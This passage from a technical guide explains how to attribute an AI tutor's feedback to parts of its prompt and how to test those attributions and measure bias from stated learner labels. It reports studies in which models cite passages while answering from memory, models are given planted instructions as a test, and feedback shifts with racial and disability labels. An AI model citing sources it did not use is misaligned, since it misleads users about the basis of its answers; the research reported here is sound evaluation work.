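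An attention weight of 0.4 on the profile line can't be read as 40 percent of the credit, because the vector it multiplies may be close to zero, or later layers may not use the result. A token's hidden state also contains information from earlier tokens, so a large weight on the first word of the essay may pass on information from the profile line. Attention rollout, an older method, follows such chains by multiplying the weights across layers. But it still leaves out the vectors being mixed and the model's other layers, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*.

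Some attention heads are nevertheless informative. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked a small model for the length of a football player's shortest field goal. One head put its largest weights on the three distances in the match report, while two others gave high weights to unrelated words. The token with the highest average score across all heads seemed arbitrary.

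Their method, AT2, therefore learns how much to rely on each head. The score of part i is:

sᵢ = Σₕ θₕ × aₕ(i)

Here aₕ(i) is the total weight that head h puts on the part's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the target, and θₕ is the learned coefficient for that head. Suppose a model has two heads, with coefficients of 2 and 0. The first head puts a weight of 0.3 on the profile line and 0.1 on the lesson, and the second puts 0 on the profile line and 0.6 on the lesson. Averaging the heads gives the lesson 0.35 and the profile line 0.15, so the lesson ranks first, but AT2 ranks the profile line first because it gives the profile line 0.6 and the lesson 0.2.

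Cohen-Wang and colleagues set the coefficients using removal experiments. For each of 2,000 training examples, they ran the model 32 times with a random half of the tokens hidden and recorded the probability of the original response each time. They then chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of that response. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single forward pass.

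They tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four sets of questions and news summaries, and on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose answers they traced to its written reasoning. AT2 beat averaged attention and gradients, and performed about as well as ContextCite's approach with many random removals. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients from the task itself. The method's page on PyPI, the index of Python software, has ready-made coefficients for a few popular models.

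Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, AT2 scores can rank the tutor's profile line above the lesson but can't show that the line doubled the probability of the comment. AT2 was also tested only on source documents and written reasoning, and standing instructions or profile lines may act through other heads. Before relying on AT2, a school platform should compare its scores with the effects of actual removals on a sample of the platform's own prompts.

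### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. It passes this score backward through the network, dividing it at each layer among that layer's inputs according to their contributions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the central rule as conservation, meaning that the contributions in every layer add up to the same output score. *AttnLRP* (2024) extended the method to attention layers, using roughly as much computation as one backward pass, and tested it on models including Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B.

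Relevance scores can depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation. You et al. give the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, with a rule that splits relevance equally between two multiplied factors. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one of the numbers to zero changes the output by 24. Integrated gradients doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the function the network computes.

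You et al. also measured how well several methods agree with leave-one-out on BERT, an older text classifier, using two sets of movie reviews. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

CP-LRP is a simpler variant that treats the attention weights as fixed and passes relevance only through the vectors being mixed. None of the methods could replace leave-one-out here. But leave-one-out gives redundant words low scores, so a method that disagrees with it is not always wrong. When You and colleagues removed many words in order of their scores, both relevance methods separated important from unimportant words better than leave-one-out, by a wide margin on the long reviews. Integrated gradients did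 badly on this test too. On the long reviews, removing the words it ranked highest did less damage than removing the ones it ranked lowest. These results come from a single classifier, and other models or baselines could give different results.

### Effects that pass through earlier sentences

A closing comment such as "Correct these four words first", like the list of misspelled words, may depend on the profile line only through the opening, "Look at your spelling". In that case, a method that measures only direct effects gives the profile line a score of zero, even though the learner might have received different advice without the line.

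Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It builds a graph whose nodes are the prompt parts and the generated sentences (or single tokens), in four steps:

1. Use any scoring method to measure how much each generated sentence depends on every prompt part and every earlier sentence.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
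3. Divide the scores for each sentence by their total, so that they add up to 1. These are the weights of the edges leading into that sentence.
4. Multiply the weights along every path from a prompt part to the target, and add up the products.

Edges run only forward because a model writes in order, and a later sentence can't affect an earlier one. The graph therefore has no loops, and every path ends. The weights into each sentence add up to 1 so that influence doesn't grow as it passes along a path. If A is the table of weights, with a row for each node and the sources of its influence in the columns, the total influence is:

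Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

A contains the direct effects, A² the effects through one intermediate sentence, and so on. I is the identity matrix.

The tutor's response gives a small example with three nodes: the profile line D, the opening S₁ and the final comment S₂. Suppose removing D lowers the log-probability of S₁ by 1.2, and removing S₁ lowers that of S₂ by 2.1. Removing D while S₁ stays in place does nothing to S₂. The edge from D to S₁ has a weight of 1.2/1.2 = 1, the edge from S₁ to S₂ has a weight of 2.1/2.1 = 1, and the direct edge from D to S₂ has a weight of 0. The influence of D on S₂ is therefore:

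0 + 1 × 1 = 1

The direct score alone was 0. But D gets the full score of 1 only because the graph contains no other prompt part, and it would still get 1 if removing it had lowered the log-probability of S₁ by just 0.01. The example becomes more realistic with the essay (F) as a fourth node. Suppose removing the essay lowers the log-probability of S₁ by 0.8 and that of S₂ by 0.9. The weights are then:

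| Sentence | From D | From F | From S₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, S₁ | 1.2/2.0 = 0.6 | 0.8/2.0 = 0.4 | |
| Final comment, S₂ | 0 | 0.9/3.0 = 0.3 | 2.1/3.0 = 0.7 |

The profile line now scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the essay 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. These scores are shares of the credit and add up to 1, so a report should give the original drops in log-probability beside them.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They combined it with five scoring methods, including integrated gradients and removing single sentences, and compared each combination with the same method's direct scores. The models had to repeat some of the facts in a list, solve arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences, and answer questions that required several facts from a long text.

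The paper's abstract reports average gains in faithfulness of up to 40 percent, but that number comes from coverage on the arithmetic problems. Coverage is the proportion of the sentences needed for the solution that receive roughly equal shares of the credit. CAGE improved it in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average and 134 percent at most. With sentence removal on the larger Llama model, coverage rose from 0.26 to 0.44, so more than half of the needed sentences still did not receive a roughly equal share. The measure also assumes that the model used every sentence a correct solution needs.

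Tests that delete the highest-scoring sentences and track the response's probability come closer to measuring faithfulness. CAGE did best in all of these comparisons, with average gains of 16 percent on arithmetic and 11 percent on the other two tasks. Walker and Ewetz did not compare it with ContextCite or AT2.

CAGE's simplifications can mislead an author. Setting negative scores to zero hides any part of the prompt that made the comment less likely, such as a rubric line that puts argument first. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping negative scores and not dividing by the total, but the results became unstable and less accurate.

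Multiplying weights along a path can also show influence that doesn't exist. The profile line might change only the wording of the opening, from "Examine" to "Look at", while the final comment depends only on the opening's topic. Both edges would have positive weights, so CAGE would credit the profile line with influencing the final comment, although changing that line would never change the comment.

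### Scores for components and weights

The methods so far trace a response to text. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead traces it to parts of the model, such as attention heads, neurons or the connections between them. The method learns one score for each component from pairs of prompts with different correct answers. For the tutor, each pair could be the same essay with and without the profile line.

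At every training step, the software draws a random number k and runs the model on the first prompt of a pair. The k highest-scoring components mostly compute as usual, while the others mostly take the values they had on the second prompt. The software then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer to the first prompt. Because k varies, training produces a single ranking in which each smaller set of components fits inside the next larger one, like the Russian dolls the method is named after. On average, a single basic training step gives a version of integrated gradients, and further training improves on it.

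Arora and colleagues compared their method with swapping components one at a time, several gradient methods, AttnLRP and two older ways of learning which components to keep. They tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark leaderboard, their method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The score measures how well the top-ranked components preserve the model's preference for the right answer. Arora and colleagues criticize it for having no upper limit and for depending mostly on large sets of components. On their own measure, which favors small sets, integrated gradients came close to their method and sometimes did better. They also applied their method to weights, and traced a difference in behavior between two versions of a model to a small share of the weights.

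A researcher can use the ranking to study how the profile line changes the tutor's comments, but the ranking doesn't score the rubric or the lesson in one learner's prompt. Arora and colleagues list scoring individual examples as future work.

### When removal is still necessary

Internal methods are worth using when a platform runs its own model and has many responses or very long prompts to score. If ContextCite needs 32 passes per response, training AT2 takes as much compute as scoring about 2,000 responses with ContextCite, and ready-made coefficients make that training unnecessary. CAGE is worth using whenever the target comes late in the response. If it scores by removing sentences, it needs only probabilities for supplied text, not the model's weights. For n prompt parts and m generated sentences, n + m passes are enough, because each pass gives the probabilities of all the later sentences.

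For a disputed comment on one learner's essay, removing parts of the prompt is still the standard test. AT2 learns from removals, and You et al. judge the other methods against them. A tester can use an internal method to find the likely parts, then remove them one at a time and together. If the profile line may affect the ending through an earlier sentence of the response, the tester also has to let the model write new responses without that line and count how many still end with advice on spelling. Re-scoring the old ending after the old opening would keep the profile line's influence on that opening.

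## Checking whether an attribution is right

A scoring method returns a number for every part of the prompt, even if the numbers are wrong. A tester can check the scores against the effects of new removals from the prompt and against causes planted in it. A method can pass one check and fail another, so a school shouldn't rely on only one.

### Predicting the effect of removal

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite with two measures. The top-k log-probability drop is the fall in the response's log-probability when the tester removes the k highest-scoring parts:

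Drop(k) = log p(R | P) − log p(R | P without the k highest-scoring parts)

If two methods score the same response, the one with the larger drop has found the more important parts. The result can depend heavily on k, so a tester should report the drop for several values of k. When the lesson (C) and the profile line (D) were each enough to produce the spelling comment, removing one lowered the log-probability by 0.025 and removing both lowered it by 2.08.

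The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores, not just the highest. The tester removes random sets of parts, adds up the scores of the parts that remain, and measures the response's probability each time. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the sums and the measured probabilities. For m removals without ties, with d as the difference between the two ranks, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

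Suppose a method gives the profile line a score of 1.2, the rubric's spelling line 0.8, the lesson 0.2 and the rubric's argument line −0.5. The instruction and the essay stay in place. Five random removals might give these invented results:

| Parts kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Probability of the comment | Measured rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, spelling, argument | 1.5 | 1 | 0.42 | 3 | 4 |
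| Profile, lesson | 1.4 | 2 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| Spelling, lesson | 1.0 | 3 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| Spelling, argument | 0.3 | 4 | 0.21 | 4 | 0 |
| Lesson, argument | −0.3 | 5 | 0.08 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the score is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The comment was less likely than predicted in the first row, perhaps because the argument line lowers its probability by more than the score of −0.5 implies. But five removals are too few to judge a method, since a random order would reach 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. ContextCite also fits its formula to random removals, so the tester should hold some out of the fit and check only against those, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest.

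The linear datamodeling score depends only on whether the summed attribution scores fall in the same order as the measured probabilities. In the example with C and D, leave-one-out gives each part 0.025, so the sums are 0.05 with both parts, 0.025 with one and 0 with neither. The measured probabilities, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.10, fall in the same order. Leave-one-out therefore gets the maximum score of 1, although its attributions miss nearly all of the joint effect.

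A measure called infidelity does detect this error. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as the average squared difference between the change the scores predict and the change the tester measures. When both C and D are missing, leave-one-out predicts that the log-probability will fall by 0.05, but it falls by 2.08, so the squared difference is about 4.1.

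### Necessity and sufficiency

Trinh and colleagues test necessity by removing the highest-scoring passages and sufficiency by keeping only those passages. They measure both by the model's accuracy on questions with known answers. Let Acc be the accuracy with the passages named in parentheses:

Sufficiency = [Acc(top k only) − Acc(none)] / [Acc(all) − Acc(none)]

Necessity = [Acc(all) − Acc(all except top k)] / [Acc(all) − Acc(none)]

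Suppose a model answers 40 percent of questions correctly without passages and 80 percent with all of them. It reaches 70 percent with only the highest-scoring passage and 75 percent with all the others. The top passage alone provides 30 of the 40 points gained, so its sufficiency is 0.75. Removing it loses only 5 of those points, so its necessity is 0.125, and the other passages can mostly replace it. Trinh and colleagues combine the two measures by taking the square root of their product, which is high only if both are high. Here it is 0.31. A writing comment has no single correct version, so a tester would replace accuracy with the share of responses that comment on spelling.

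Necessity and sufficiency can favor different explanations of the same response, as Shanklin and colleagues prove. For example, the tutor's full prompt might give the spelling comment a probability of 0.80:

| Explanation | Probability without this part | Probability with only this part |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson caused the comment | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The rubric caused the comment | 0.55 | 0.30 |

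The rubric is more necessary, but the lesson is closer to sufficient. For an author who wants fewer spelling comments, the first column is the relevant one because it shows what happens when each part is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such criteria must be justified by what the explanation is for, since requiring explanations to be faithful doesn't determine which criterion to use.

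### Content the model already knows

Trinh and colleagues tested how attribution methods score supporting passages whose content the model already knows. They controlled what the models had learned by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on cybersecurity documents, and kept the original "base" versions for comparison.

Each of the 1,987 multiple-choice questions had six relevant passages, three from the training documents and three from documents left out of the training. GPT-4o joined the shuffled passages into one continuous text. The models clearly learned from the training, because their accuracy without any passages rose from 42.2 to 76.6 percent for Llama and from 53.8 to 96.8 percent for the smaller Qwen model.

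They then compared how ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM ranked the passages for the base and fine-tuned versions of each model. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which is based on the share of passages that two rankings have in common among the top one, the top two and so on. At their setting, agreement on the top passage gets half the weight and overlap in the top two gets a quarter. Identical rankings score 1, and two random orders of six passages would score about 0.32. The last three columns give the combined necessity and sufficiency score for the single highest-scoring passage, measured on the base models.

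| Method | Agreement, Llama 3 8B | Agreement, Qwen3 8B | Agreement, Qwen3 32B | Combined, Llama 3 8B | Combined, Qwen3 8B | Combined, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

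For Llama 3 8B, agreement was 0.36 to 0.43, not far above chance. TracLLM usually found the most useful passages, but its rankings were among the least consistent. Trinh and colleagues' overall measure, the harmonic mean of agreement and the combined score, never exceeded 0.48, whether a method selected one, two or three passages.

They also tried to use the scores to tell the two kinds of passages apart, on questions that only the fine-tuned model could answer without passages. Their added rules treated a low score as a sign that the model already had the content. Accuracy stayed near the 50 percent expected from guessing and was 52 percent at best. Changing the threshold didn't help. The failure is understandable, because a passage that is useless for the question also gets a low score.

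The low agreement has more than one possible explanation. Trinh and colleagues report no comparison between two runs on the same model, or between the original model and one fine-tuned on unrelated text, so some of the disagreement may come from methods that are unstable regardless of what the model has learned. The scores of ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM did fall after fine-tuning, as expected if the models needed the passages less. TokenShapley's scores barely changed, yet its rankings agreed only slightly better on the two smaller models. Knowledge from brief fine-tuning may also behave differently from knowledge from a model's original training.

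A low score for a known passage may not be a mistake. If removing the passage no longer affects the answer, the score correctly describes the text's effect on that model, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues call such scores unintuitive rather than wrong. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude from the score that the passage is irrelevant.

Removal-based measures can't reveal that mistake because they test the scores by removing text from the same model's prompt. Suppose the tutor learned the lesson's rule about evidence in training, and removing the lesson lowers the log-probability of a statement by 0.025. A score of 0.025 for the lesson predicts that drop exactly, so it passes the test, but a lesson on an unrelated subject could get the same score and pass too.

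Methods also tend to score better on measures that resemble them. Leave-one-out calculates the same drop that one measure uses for the top part, and ContextCite is fitted to random removals like those in the linear datamodeling score. In Trinh and colleagues' tests on three ordinary datasets of questions and news summaries, ContextCite had linear datamodeling scores of 0.77 to 0.97, but these scores don't show how it performs on content the model already learned in training.

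### Changing a fact instead of removing it

A tester can check whether a tutor used a cited lesson or its own memory by changing a fact in the lesson and asking again. Suppose a history lesson gives 1869 as the year a railroad was completed, and the tutor repeats the date and cites the lesson. The tester changes 1869 to 1872 throughout the lesson and repeats the question. If the tutor now answers 1872, it used the lesson, and if it still answers 1869, it relied on memory.

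Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and on Llama-3.1-8B. Excluding unclear cases, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the answers came from memory. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of those answers carried a citation. The edited passages contradicted the answers, but the citations would have looked correct if the passages had not been edited.

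How often a model answers from memory instead of the passage depends on how believable the new fact is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory in 4.6 percent of cases. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, it did so in 16.3 percent. A model may be right to reject an impossible date, so the small changes better estimate how often it ignores a passage. In about a quarter of all cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the false date but also said that the source seemed wrong.

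The tester also has to change every copy of the fact. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". After they fixed this and excluded cases where the question contained the value, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. In a tutoring system, the fact may also appear in an earlier turn.

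Asking the question without the lesson is a useful first step, but it shows only whether the model knows the answer. The same model could produce 220 of the tested facts without any passages, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases. Attribution scores did not reliably show whether an answer came from memory or from a passage either. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Abbas and colleagues found that ContextCite scored 0.51 on this model and leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models.

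A low attribution score isn't a good reason for the author to delete a lesson. Even if the tutor didn't need the lesson, citing it gives the learner a place to check the statement, and another model may need it. If the lesson contains no date or number to change, the tester can reverse a piece of advice, such as whether evidence should come before or after a claim. Testing several facts is better than testing one, because a model may have learned some parts of a lesson in training and not others.

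### Planted causes and random scores

A tester can check the scores against a known answer by planting a cause. For example, the tester could add "Always mention commas in the first sentence" to lesson C and confirm that the tutor's comments mention commas only when that sentence is present. An accurate method should then give the planted sentence the highest score for the words about commas.

The confirmation matters because planted text may not have its intended effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted text to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize an article, but in one case the model instead wrote a computer program for summarizing it. ContextCite did not rank the planted text first. In another case, a planted instruction to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, changed only a small part of an answer about a Japanese player. ContextCite ranked the instruction among the top three parts, but not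 first. Scoring only the words that the planted text should change makes the test fairer.

Obvious instructions are easy to find, so the tester should also plant harder cases. Two copies of the same sentence test how a method handles redundancy, and an invented school rule tests how it handles a fact that the model can't have learned in training. Another case is a decoy passage. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used decoys that contained the correct answer word for word in an unrelated context. For the tutor, a decoy might be "The spelling bee is on Friday". If the method gives the decoy a high score but removing it doesn't change the comment's probability, the method is probably reacting to matching words.

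To see how well a method would do by luck, the tester can shuffle its scores among the parts many times and recalculate the log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score each time. The real scores should do clearly better than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

Length matters in this comparison because removing a 400-word lesson usually disturbs the prompt more than removing an eight-word profile line. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore uses a random baseline that changes as many tokens as the tested methods do on average. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that standard measures can be unfair when methods remove different amounts of information.

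Some methods may also favor certain words or positions regardless of their effect on the response. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) looked for such preferences in a setting where neither words nor positions gave any information about the correct label. A tester can run a similar test by putting a harmless sentence at the start, middle and end of the tutor's prompt. If removing the sentence never changes the response, but the method gives it a high score at the end, the method favors that position.

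### Paraphrases, order and replacements

A useful score shouldn't depend on incidental wording. To check this, the tester can paraphrase the profile line in several ways, reorder the rubric, lesson and profile line, and score every version. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested its own attribution method, RISE, in this way. Under paraphrasing, the rank correlation between scores was 0.69 on average, and 86 percent of the top five parts stayed the same. The set of top few parts may therefore be more reliable than their exact order.

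When rewording the prompt changes the ranking, the model may be responding differently to the new wording, or the scoring method may be unstable. To find out which, the tester removes the profile line from each version and compares how much the response changes. If removing the line has the same effect in each version but the scores differ, the scoring method is unstable. Stable scores can still be wrong, since a method that always gives the profile line the highest score would pass every paraphrase test.

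The tester should also try more than one replacement for removed text, because deletion can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

Unrelated text can cause different problems. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model answered 83.7 percent of questions correctly without any retrieved passages, about six percentage points more than with them. But when given three true passages on other topics and told to answer only from the passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The researchers had to change that instruction for the test without passages, so the two conditions weren't perfectly matched.

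Only deleting the retrieved passages would suggest that they were slightly harmful, whereas replacing them would suggest that the model couldn't answer without them. A tutor told to use only the course material could show the same contrast. For the profile line, the tester could compare the effects of deleting it, replacing it with a neutral line of similar length, and changing the designation.

### Symptoms and likely causes

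| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| All parts score near zero | Redundant parts, or a target that follows from an earlier sentence of the response | Remove parts together, and score the earlier sentence |
| A lesson supports the statement but scores near zero | The model already knows the content, or another part repeats it | Change a fact in every copy and ask again |
| The linear datamodeling score is high, but predicted changes have the wrong size | The scores have the right order but the wrong scale | Calculate infidelity, including for joint removals |
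| A part is sufficient but not necessary | Other parts can replace it | Remove it together with the parts that might replace it |
| A part is necessary but not sufficient | The response needs several parts together | Test the part in combination with others |
| A planted sentence does not rank first | The plant did not work, the target is too broad, or the method is inaccurate | Compare responses with and without the plant, then score only the affected words |
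| Shuffled scores do as well as the real ones | Too few removals, or scores that contain no useful information | Add removals, then try another method |
| Rankings change with wording or order | The model responds differently, or the method is unstable | Measure the effect of removal in each version |
| Deletion and replacement give opposite results | Deletion damaged the remaining text, or an instruction refers to the removed part | Read the altered prompts and report both results |
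| Scores change after a model update | The new model knows different content or uses the prompt differently | Repeat the checks on the new model |

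## Measuring what a stated fact about the learner changes

Removing the profile line (D) from one learner's prompt shows how the line affected one comment. A school also needs to know how the line affects feedback in general, for example whether the tutor opens with spelling more often when a profile lists the student as an English language learner. A tester can measure this with a counterfactual experiment by changing one stated attribute while keeping the essay and the rest of the prompt the same, generating many responses to each version, and comparing them on a feature defined beforehand.

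### Designing the prompts

The tester should choose the feature before reading any responses. Two large sets of feedback always differ in some way, and a tester who looks for differences first will find some that arose by chance. "The first comment is about spelling or grammar" is a good feature because two readers will usually agree on whether a response has it.

A language model can do the sorting if the tester hides the label from it and checks its judgments against those of human readers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether advice was too agreeable, and it matched the majority of three human readers on 81.5 percent of 300 sampled responses. If such a judge errs equally often in both directions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 2 × 0.815 − 1 = 0.63, so a true difference of 0.30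 would appear as 0.19.

Each response needs to come from a new conversation, because earlier prompts can affect the result. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical student writing under different demographic profiles. The scores depended on cues about race, income and schooling, but also on the order of the prompts within a conversation.

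As with a single removal, the result depends on what replaces the profile line:

| Alternative to the real line | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No line | The whole effect of having the line in the prompt |
| An opposite label, such as "native speaker of English" | The gap between two designations, including any effect of the opposite label |
| An irrelevant fact, such as the student's homeroom number | The effect of the designation beyond that of mentioning any fact about the student |

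Replacing an explicit label with a name changes what the experiment tests. A name may suggest ethnicity, gender, age and social class at once, and the model may not respond to it as a sign of any of them. A weak effect of the name "Juan" therefore doesn't show that the label "Hispanic" has a weak effect.

### Forty responses with the line and forty without

Suppose the tester generates 40 responses to one essay with line D and 40 without it. The feedback leads with spelling in 26 responses with the line and in 14 without. The shares are 0.65 and 0.35, a difference of 0.30. With n responses per prompt, the standard error of the difference is:

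SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[0.65 × 0.35/40 + 0.35 × 0.65/40] = 0.107

The 95 percent interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.107, or about 0.09 to 0.51. The line very probably makes the tutor more likely to open with spelling on this essay, but 40 responses are too few to tell whether the effect is modest or very large.

This result describes a tendency, so, as in the earlier example with a hundred runs, the learner can't tell from the counts whether the line changed her own comment.

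Random variation can look like an effect in small samples. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) illustrates racial bias with a third-grade essay that ChatGPT scored higher when the prompt called the student "White" than when it said "Black". But two scores can differ even when the prompts are identical, so a pair like this is only persuasive if the gap persists over many repetitions. Larger samples vary too. If the true share of responses with some feature is 0.65, the shares in two sets of 40 responses to the same prompt would differ by 0.21 or more about one time in twenty. Generating a second set from an unchanged prompt shows this variation directly.

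### More responses or more essays

Forty responses to one essay say little about other essays. To estimate the average effect, the tester needs many essays, each with both prompts. With m essays and k responses per prompt for each essay, the variance of the estimated average effect is approximately:

Var = τ²/m + 2σ²/(mk)

τ² is the variance in the line's true effect between essays, and σ² is the variance between responses to the same prompt. Extra responses per essay reduce only the error from σ², while extra essays reduce the error from both. If τ is 0.20, σ² is 0.24, and each essay has two prompts, 800 responses give a standard error of 0.072 with ten essays and 40 responses per prompt, but 0.036 with 400 essays and one response per prompt.

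The analysis should use the fact that each essay appears with both prompts. An essay full of misspelled words may attract a spelling comment either way, and comparing each essay with itself removes this source of variation. Suppose the tester gets one response per prompt for 200 essays:

| | Spelling first without the line | Another topic first without the line |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling first with the line | 70 | 50 |
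| Another topic first with the line | 20 | 60 |

Only the 50 and the 20 contribute to the difference, which is (50 − 20)/200 = 0.15. Its standard error is √[50 + 20 − (50 − 20)²/200]/200 = 0.040, so the interval is 0.07 to 0.23. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give a wider interval, from 0.05 to 0.25. If the tester has several responses per essay, they should first average them within each essay, because responses to the same essay are not independent.

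### The *Marked Pedagogies* experiment

For each of 600 essays, Tan and colleagues collected one response to each version of the prompt. The essays came from two assignments. In one, students wrote to their principal about compulsory community service, and in the other they argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. The baseline prompt asked for comments on passages of the essay to help the student revise. For most attributes, Tan and colleagues tested both a label and a contrasting label, but they compared the English-learner and learning-disability labels only with the baseline.

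Tan and colleagues did not choose a feature such as "spelling first". Instead, they searched for words that separated the two sets of feedback, using the log-odds ratio. Let a word occur a times among the A words of one set and b times among the B words of the other. The method adds prior counts, π for the word and Π for all words, to both sets:

δ = log[(a + π)/(A + Π − a − π)] − log[(b + π)/(B + Π − b − π)]

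z = δ / √[1/(a + π) + 1/(b + π)]

The prior comes from the pooled counts of both sets and keeps rare words from producing extreme ratios. For example, suppose "spelling" occurs 300 times in 50,000 words of labeled feedback and 150 times in 50,000 words of unlabeled feedback. The raw odds are about twice as high with the label. If the prior is the pooled counts, 450 occurrences in 100,000 words, the odds ratio shrinks to 1.25 and z is 4.1.

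They kept words that occurred at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, and then removed function words and words about the essay topics. From the words that passed for more than one model, they took the 20 with the highest scores for each label. A label's concentration measure is the percentage of the remaining words in a piece of feedback that belong to its 20:

C = 100 × (occurrences of the 20 words) / (all counted words)

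A regression then estimated how each prompt changed this percentage, adjusting for the students' real characteristics, the essay's score, the assignment and the model. The changes below are in percentage points relative to the baseline prompt.

| Label | Baseline share | Change with the label | Change with the contrasting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not meet academic standards | 10.6% | +2.4 | −4.3 (exceeds them) |
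| English language learner | 4.9% | +3.8 | |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | +3.3 | |
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 | +0.4 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 | +0.3 (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 | +0.3 (White) |
| Female | 6.1% | +0.6 | −0.4 (male) |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | +4.3 | +1.0 (motivated) |

The label "Black" had the largest effect relative to its baseline, raising the share of words typical of that label by 180 percent. Part of each label's effect comes from mentioning race at all, since "White" raised the share of words typical of each of the other three racial labels. The effect of "Black" falls from 1.9 to 1.5 percentage points when the comparison is with "White" instead of no label.

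When the student was labeled "Black", the feedback used more words of praise and more words about personal experience, and it used "evidence", "unclear" and "grammar" less often. Feedback for students labeled as having a learning disability more often called for "shorter" and "simpler" writing. Several labels brought more praise and less criticism, which may feel kind but gives students less information about how to improve.

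The sizes in the table are probably somewhat too large, because Tan and colleagues chose the words from the same feedback in which they then counted them. Choosing the words on half of the essays and counting them on the other half would avoid this. The z-scores also treat every word as a separate observation, although one comment may repeat "spelling" five times.

Requiring a word to pass in at least two of the four models reduces false positives. If the models vary independently, an unaffected word would pass by chance about 1.4 percent of the time under this rule, compared with 5 percent for a single model.

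The word lists generalize better for some labels than for others. When Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for the two assignments, 63 to 72 percent of the top words matched for learning needs and motivation, but only 24 to 38 percent matched for race and gender. Many of the remaining words were near-synonyms. Still, a school that tests for racial stereotypes with a fixed word list could miss those that appear with a new assignment.

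Names alone had weaker effects that partly followed the same pattern. Names common among Black students raised the share of words typical of the "Black" label, and names that suggested a student was not White or not male slightly raised the share of words typical of the "learning disability" and "unmotivated" labels.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no direct replication on newer ones. Related experiments on newer models have had mixed results.

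### Gender cues in the essay and in the prompt

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four other models on 600 student essays. In the implicit condition, they swapped gendered words in the essay, so that "he" became "she" and "Cowboys" became "Cowgirls". Half of the essays originally had male words and half female words. In the explicit condition, the essay stayed the same and the prompt described John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex from a mixed school.

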